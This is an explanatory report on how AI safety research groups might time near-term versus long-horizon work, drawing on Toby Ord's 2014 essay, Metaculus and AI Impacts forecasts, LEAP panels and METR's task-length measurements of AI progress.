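# Revising AI safety research schedules as timeline forecasts shortened after 2020

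## What is a safety research schedule, and why does it depend on a timeline forecast?

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems, especially ones far more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Much of their work helps only if they finish it before a particular technology arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

How a group of ten safety researchers should divide its work depends on when advanced AI will arrive, which the group has to guess. Some of them could work on present systems, for instance on better tests for false statements by language models, and have something usable within a year. Others could work on a theory that needs eight years before anyone can apply it. If advanced AI arrives in five years, the theory will come too late. If it arrives in twenty, the tests will probably fit only systems that nobody uses any more, and the group will wish it had put more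 people on the theory.

A safety research schedule is a plan for how much work of each kind a group (or a whole field) will do each year before transformative AI arrives, and how fast it will use up its money and people. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use the similar term "spending schedule" for the share of their capital that funders spend each year. Many forecasters moved their dates for transformative AI much closer after 2020, so a schedule made for the old dates may no longer fit.

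A project's lead time is the time between its start and its first useful result. Near-term work should have a lead time of about three years or less, and usually deals with existing systems or their direct successors. Long-horizon work has a lead time of about five years or more; examples are foundational theory, new research fields and training people from scratch. The essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes a similar distinction. Its slower examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Its quicker examples are interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers how it produces its answers, and AI control, the search for safeguards that hold even if the model's goals are bad.

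Writers on AI ethics often use "near-term" to mean harms that AI already causes, such as loss of privacy or biased algorithms. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people's use of the term conflated how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Lead time is separate from all of these. A one-year monitoring project is near-term work even if the disaster it is meant to prevent is decades away. Training specialists in algorithmic bias over ten years is long-horizon work, although the bias already causes harm.

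### Why the median is not enough

A forecaster who takes the uncertainty seriously gives a probability for every possible arrival date. The whole set is the timeline distribution. Its median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, and people often quote the median alone. That leaves out much of what the ten researchers need. Here are two invented forecasts, with the chance (in per cent) that transformative AI arrives in each year from now:

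| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded forecast | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Back-loaded forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 50 |

The front-loaded and back-loaded forecasts both have their median at the end of year 10. Suppose that the theory helps if AI arrives after year 8, and that the work on present systems is ready after one year and out of date after year 5. On the front-loaded forecast, the theory has a 55% chance of being ready in time, and the work on present systems has a 26% chance of being current when AI arrives. On the back-loaded forecast, the chances are 75% and 5%.

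Under the front-loaded forecast, the group should therefore prefer work on present systems only if a timely result is worth about twice as much as a timely theory. Under the back-loaded forecast, the result would have to be worth about fifteen times as much. The tenth person on a project usually adds less than the second, so the group might well split its staff under either forecast, but the two splits would be very different, and the group couldn't see that from the median.

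The hazard rate is the probability that the system arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. It equals the forecast's original probability for that year divided by the probability that the system has not arrived by the start of the year. In year 1 the hazard rate is 8% on the front-loaded forecast and 1% on the back-loaded one. By year 10 the back-loaded forecast has the higher rate, about 21% (13/63) compared with about 4% (2/52) on the front-loaded one. A group that reaches year 10 without transformative AI should plan with these rates, because the original yearly probabilities don't account for the system not having arrived in the first nine years.

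Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but he still gives more than a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

### One reason to wait and four to hurry

Twelve years earlier, Ord had asked in a short essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), how the value of an hour of work depends on when someone does it. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and AI is the essay's main example.

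Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. He gives the example of a person who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. That person may later find that AI was not the most pressing risk, that self-improvement was not the part of AI that mattered, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that it would have been better to work on policy. In each case, the person would have achieved more by waiting until the problem was clearer. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

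He contrasts this with course setting, which means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. For example, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, might be building up specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills. Noticing this sooner would mean less waste.

Self-improvement is also best done early. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. A university degree is more useful early in a career because it leaves more years to use it. Likewise, the sooner an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

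Early labour can also grow into more labour later. Money invested at a real return of a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement building can do far better. Ord guesses that an early hour spent persuading others to join could yield a hundred hours later. Over 25 years, that would take growth of about 20% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which dates of arrival offer the most influence, puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year, so the guess isn't absurd. But the growth would have to last, and Ord expects a plateau once the people who are easiest to reach have joined. He also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

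Serial depth, the number of steps researchers must take one after another, is the consideration Ord is least sure of. Deep research may be like building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. But the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how that weighed against the risk of working on the wrong problem.

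*A note about differential technological development* gives serial depth much more weight, arguing that serial labour is the real bottleneck in alignment, the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If the ten researchers' eight-year theory is eight years of work that people can share, eight of them might finish it in little more than a year, so they have time to wait and see. If it is eight one-year steps that each depend on the one before, hiring more people won't get it done sooner.

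### The forecast behind the advice

Ord needed a date to turn these considerations into advice. He took it from a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and wrote up in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups of experts when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied. The median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of such a machine was 2040. Among the 29 who replied from the group of the hundred most cited authors in AI, the median was 2050.

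Ord read this as "something like 25 to 35 years" before most of the risk from AI would occur. Over that span, nearsightedness counts heavily against early research on specific risks, while growth and self-improvement have decades to produce results. He therefore recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the following decade, with most of the research on specific risks coming in later decades. He favored building general-purpose resources first, such as money, political influence and committed people, because they are useful whatever the last steps turn out to be. Career advice would shift in the same way, from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

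He allowed for some early research on specific risks, because it could show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give a young movement something to present to donors. But he saw these as ways to support course setting, self-improvement or growth.

The essay uses only the medians, and the rest of the survey makes its plan look riskier. Müller and Bostrom also asked for the year by which respondents saw a 10% chance, and the median answer was 2022, eight years after Ord wrote. A field that put off most of its specific research for a decade was therefore accepting, on its own chosen forecast, at least one chance in ten that the machines would come first. The survey even contains a real case of one median with different early years. The most cited authors and the members of the Greek association for AI both gave 2050 for a 50% chance, but for a 10% chance the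 Greek group said 2020 and the top authors 2024. (With 26 and 29 replies, the gap may be noise.)

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also starts from uncertainty about the date. It concludes that, other things being equal, it is better to work earlier and to work on risks that might come early. Research finished early is available whether the danger comes soon or late.

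A reader of Ord's forum copy of the essay raised a different objection within days of its appearance. The reader argued that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about it attracts talkers, and that people learn things from concrete work that they can't learn from planning. If that is right, research and growth are much harder to separate than a schedule that puts one before the other implies. The forum recirculated the essay in January 2026 and asked whether the community had spent the decade well. One of the few people who replied thought the community should have put more into growth, since it still didn't have enough talent and power to deal with the big problems.

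### The same reasoning with ten years less

If the survey's dates had been 2030 and 2040, Ord's 25 to 35 years would have been 15 to 25, and the size of each of his considerations would have changed. At 10% annual growth, an hour spent on movement building would turn into about 11 hours over 25 years but only about 4 over 15. At 25% growth, it would turn into about 265 hours over 25 years but only about 28 over 15. A four-year degree would leave 11 years to use it instead of 21.

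Nearsightedness also weakens, because the problem is closer and easier to see. Ord gives no formula for this, but he roughly guessed that early specific research might be worth a tenth as much as later research, and early work on growth ten times as much. Growth work would then be a hundred times as valuable as specific research at the start. If that advantage shrinks by the same percentage each year and disappears after 25 years, it is about sixteenfold with 15 years to go and about two and a half times with five. So building general resources still comes first at 15 years, but by a smaller margin.

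The plan fails on a shorter timeline because of serial depth, the time needed for research steps that must be done in sequence. A field with 25 years can spend ten building resources and have fifteen left for research. If it has only 15 years, the same ten leave five, which is too few for a theory that needs eight. Work on that theory has to start within seven years, even if the field is still growing fast and researchers aren't sure they have picked the right theory. And since the 15 years are a median, there is an even chance that the field has less time than that.

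Most of the reasons for building capacity first no longer apply if only a year or two is left. Forethought considers a scenario where AI research runs without human researchers by the end of 2027. The safety community probably couldn't spend most of its money by then, and outreach to school and college students would be much less useful than if the date were 2035. Detailed plans that use existing techniques would be more useful.

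The time left before a forecast date also shrinks when the forecast stays the same. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. That is close to the survey date of 2040 that he used in 2014, although the survey asked about a somewhat different kind of machine. But the forecast date was 26 years away in 2014 and is 12 years away now. The decade he set aside for building general resources ended in 2024, so by the essay's reasoning, even someone whose forecast had hardly moved would be shifting towards specific research by now.

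## How far did crowd forecasts and expert surveys move after 2020?

Ord's date for transformative AI was nearly the same in 2026 as the one he had borrowed in 2014, but most groups that forecast advanced AI repeatedly over these years moved their dates earlier, some by decades. How far they moved depends on who was forecasting and what they counted as the arrival of advanced AI. Hardly any used the term "transformative AI". They forecast "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "high-level machine intelligence", each with their own definition.

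### Two Metaculus questions with similar names

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, which the site combines into a community median. It has two forecasts for AGI, although writers on AI often quote "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" as if there were only one.

The easier question is about "weakly general AI". In an early version of its page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system has to pass four tests:

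- It holds a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
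- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The harder question, about "general AI", requires a system to get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine and who can send it images and sound. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body, and score highly on MMLU (exam questions from dozens of academic subjects) and APPS (programming problems). Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, warns that a system could pass all of these tests and still not be independent enough to replace a human worker. Neither question is a forecast of transformative AI, though the second comes closer.

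The two questions have often been confused. A popular chart shows the Metaculus forecast for AGI falling "from 50 years to 5" between 2020 and 2025, or from about 2070 to about 2030. But Metaculus medians were also recorded near 2032 in late 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and 2040 in October 2022. If all these figures came from one question, the forecast would have moved from 2070 to 2032 within months and then out to 2047.

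The 2032 figure most likely belongs to the weakly general question and the rest to the general one. The weakly general question is easier to satisfy, so its date should be earlier. Its original title also used the phrase "the first Artificial General Intelligence system", so anyone who quoted it would naturally have called it the AGI forecast. The "5" at the end of the popular chart fits only the general question, whose median in 2025 was five to seven years away, compared with about two years for the weakly general question. The "50" at the start is the least reliable number, because the general question opened only in August 2020. A new question's median comes from few forecasts and can swing a lot, so October 2021 is a safer place to start.

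| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about 2032 | about 2070 (doubtful) |
| October 2021 | | 2047 |
| October 2022 | | 2040 |
| 2025 | October 2027 | mid-2030 and July 2032 (two readings) |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 | |
| About July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Of the 2025 figures, mid-2030 comes from Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from a later Metaculus page for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. The early 2026 figure and the latest medians also come from Metaculus.

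On the general question, the forecast for AGI fell from about 26 years away in October 2021 to a little over four in July 2026. Nearly five years of that 22-year drop were elapsed time, so the forecast date moved about 17 years earlier. Most of that move had happened by 2025.

The forecast for weakly general AI has hardly moved since 2025, although AI improved enormously in that time. The question's odd conditions are probably part of the reason. The system can't have trained on more than ten SAT exams, but a model trained on much of the internet presumably has. Somebody also has to run the tests or credibly announce that a system would pass, so the forecast partly reflects how likely that is. Forecasters did shorten their estimate of the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence, from 42 months in 2025 to 28 months by mid-2026.

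The July 2026 distribution for general AI is still wide. The forecasters put a quarter of their probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

### What AI researchers expected

People who forecast AI on a website as a hobby may be more excited about it than most people are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has instead surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It helped run the first survey in 2016 and repeated it with nearly the same questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

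The researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Actual replacement of the workers may come well after that date. Other questions covered the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Responses analysed | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
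|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for every task moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by twelve years between AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), run that summer, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), run that October. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which is the obvious explanation. But AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two conferences to six conferences and journals, so the two groups of respondents weren't quite comparable.

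AI Impacts collected the answers to the newest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. The 2042 forecast therefore reflects what academic and other publishing researchers thought in December 2024, and people closer to the newest systems may have disagreed even then.

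The survey's response rate in 2023 was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. A rate that low could skew the results if people who were enthusiastic or worried about AI were more likely to reply. The team checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This eases concern about traits the team could look up, such as where someone works, but it can't rule out that people with strong views about AI replied more often.

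#### How three answers become one date

The survey medians also depend on calculations that news reports leave out. Each researcher gives only three points. Some are asked for the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches, for example, 10%, 50% and 90%. Others are given fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities, which tends to produce later dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a continuous distribution to each person's points and combine all the distributions into one, both of which require judgement.

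Suppose that three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the group's combined median is earlier than 2040, even though two of the three have their own medians after 2040. AI Impacts averages in this way, so a minority who are very confident of early arrival can make the survey's date earlier. That date may therefore differ from the one the median researcher gave, although people often quote it as the median researcher's view.

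#### Why every job takes 56 years longer than every task

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later. The gap had been 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022.

Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain some of it. One possible reason is that before giving a date for all occupations, researchers consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they think machines will take over last. That may bring to mind obstacles that don't occur to someone who reads the abstract phrase "every task".

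The gap between the every-task date and the full-automation date is far bigger than the 19 years by which the every-task date moved from 2016 to 2024. A planner who used the full-automation date would have almost no reason to hurry. The direction of change is safer to trust than either date, because both have moved earlier since 2022. In 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

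#### The people who were asked twice

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019. The 296 researchers who answered gave a 50% chance by 2060 of a somewhat easier milestone, machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own because Zhang's team reworded many questions.

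Unlike the others, the 2019 survey included some of the same people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that they had become more sceptical. But it suggests that the researchers' forecasts weren't already shortening before 2020.

The 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys sampled mostly different people, and the field grew very fast in those years. Some of the drop from 2059 to 2042 may therefore come from newcomers who joined because they expected great things of AI, rather than from people changing their minds.

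### Why panels of forecasters gave later dates

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The organisers used Nick Bostrom's judgement to decide when AGI had arrived. The typical superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would say AGI existed by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The median on Metaculus' general question was about 2040 that autumn.

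Not all forecasters with good records predicted late dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team that had won several forecasting competitions, published a median of about 2041, almost the same as the Metaculus crowd's. Many of its members had long been interested in AI risk, which may mean that they knew more about the subject, or that they had come to it because they already found early dates plausible.

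The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

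That is about 20 years later than the Metaculus median of a few months afterwards. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which panelists gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that AGI then arrives by 2050 gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the combined probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. LEAP's experts therefore expect AGI even later than the headline date, though this calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

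The panelists were also forecasting their own agreement, because LEAP's question counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of them accept that it exists. If they are slow to agree, the date moves later even if the technology already exists. A critic who commented on the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, had objected to a related problem in an earlier round. Panelists had estimated what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to say it had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording. The AGI question does produce a real probability, but it is the probability that most panelists will accept that AGI exists.

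The definition explains less than one might expect. LEAP's AGI has to beat very good professionals in every desk job at a limited cost, which is far more than Metaculus's definition requires. But it doesn't need a body, while the Metaculus system has to build a model car.

The choice of forecasters probably matters more. In the winter of 2024–25 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey of its own, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later reviewed. The 421 people who took part had mostly come through the Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. AI Impacts' researchers, answering at about the same time and with the same definition, gave 2042. A gap of twelve years is left when the definition and the date are the same, and most of it must come from who was answering. (AI Impacts'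 averaging and its two ways of asking may account for some.)

The institute compared the answers of 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so newcomers can't explain the rise, but it is small for nine months in which AI moved so quickly.

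### How accurate were the earlier forecasts?

Until forecasts for 2050 can be scored, shorter forecasts by similar people offer some evidence of their accuracy. A panel that keeps underestimating next year's AI may also place later milestones too far in the future.

Epoch AI's review covers the AI Digest participants' forecasts for the end of 2025. Five of the questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI:

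| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

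The participants predicted the test scores well, apart from Cybench. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave some of them a higher starting point on three of the tests. They did worse on what AI would do outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that even with an up-to-date figure, the growth rates many of them assumed would have led to about $19 billion at most. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem,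 when about 0.6% did.

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI and careers, looked at a longer period and more groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd found that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. If company leaders said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good guess.

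Some of the misses were large. Most panelists expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in the spring. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 94% by September 2026. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts ended up, or were on course to end up, within the stated range, and the other two were much too slow.

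AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The same researchers' date for machines that do every task better than people was 2042. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, but they don't suggest that the respondents had one clear picture of the future.

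These results are a good reason to move the slower panels' near-term forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move the arrival date by the same amount. All the misses come from one 18-month period and may have a common cause. Todd's own early forecasts were too slow largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often assumed a rate between the old and new ones. Other forecasters may have done the same. Todd was also partly grading his own forecasts. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and such effects are closer to what "transformative" means than a score on a mathematics test.

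Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on their 2025 forecasts as people who expected it later, though the later group did very slightly better. Two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do everything, if one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard.

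### The disagreement in late 2026

The surprises of 2026 led some people who had expected a longer wait to shorten their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He thought it would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In the same week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027.

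Two weeks later Patel recorded a conversation between the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Both thought that a 20% chance was already enough to demand a serious plan.

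The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the survey, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least some of the disagreement, then, is about what AGI means. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, similarly complains that people making the November forecasts were often predicting different milestones.

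These differences still matter for a research group. If the ten researchers started their eight-year theory at the end of 2026, they would finish it at the end of 2034. Under each source's own definition of arrival, the theory would have roughly a one in three chance of being ready in time on Metaculus' July distribution for general AI, an even chance on Alexander's, and a better than 80% chance on the LEAP experts' figures.

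## What did extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do add to the forecasts?

The crowds and panels gave opinions about a distant date. Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to extend a measured trend, because the tasks that AI systems can complete have been getting longer at a fairly steady rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of these tasks. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's measurements for its forecasts and, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

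### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the AI is usually several times faster. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with several colleagues at METR, introduced the measure in March 2025.

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them as they do it. If several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, so a one-hour attempt and a four-hour attempt give a length of two hours. If nobody succeeds, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the length.

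METR then has each AI model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR fits h and β separately to each AI model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

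If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1 but only about 1.2 hours with a slope of 0.6. The second case is close to what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks that should have been easy for it. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. With the steeper curve, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

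A 50% success rate is also an average, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

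METR's tasks are tidier than most work, because each is self-contained and a program can usually score the result. The people METR times start a task with little background, as a new employee would, so someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Nearly all the tasks involve computers. METR found similar growth in task length in other fields, but from very different starting points.

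### How quickly has the horizon doubled?

The first paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with 228 tasks instead of 170. How fast the horizon seems to grow depends on which years go into the calculation:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
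|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new set of tasks in version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, though AI progress itself hadn't changed. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

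The speed-up within each column is better supported. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that METR's trend became 40% faster around October 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks, began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Both changes came at about the time companies began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

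*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, argues that growth in the length of tasks AI can do will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times while it is a small part of the budget, but after that the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

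The newest measurements are the least certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with error bars from 170 to 729 minutes. It put Opus 4.6 at an estimated 12 hours, with error bars from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR simply has too few long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 that take at least eight hours, none takes more than 30, and for only five of the 31 did METR have times from people who had completed them. The other lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. A handful of tasks can therefore change the result a lot. If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to about 7, almost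 entirely because the model did so well on a few public machine-learning problems. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.)

### From 12 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To get from 12 hours to 167, the horizon has to double about 3.8 times (log₂(167/12)). At the average doubling time since 2019, 196 days, that would take 24.5 months from February 2026, until early 2028. At the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, it would take a little over 16 months, until mid-2027, about eight months sooner.

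The error bars on the starting point move it further:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | One-month tasks at 196 days | One-month tasks at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | late 2028 | end of 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | early 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | autumn 2026 | summer 2026 |

Even at the faster rate, the two ends of the error bars give arrival dates 16 months apart. Both dates in the bottom row have already passed, but METR couldn't have confirmed them with tasks of 30 hours or less.

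In March 2025, METR extrapolated that AI would become able to do one-month tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. With the same seven-month doubling time, the central date is now early 2028, because the models of 2025 and early 2026 exceeded the earlier trend.

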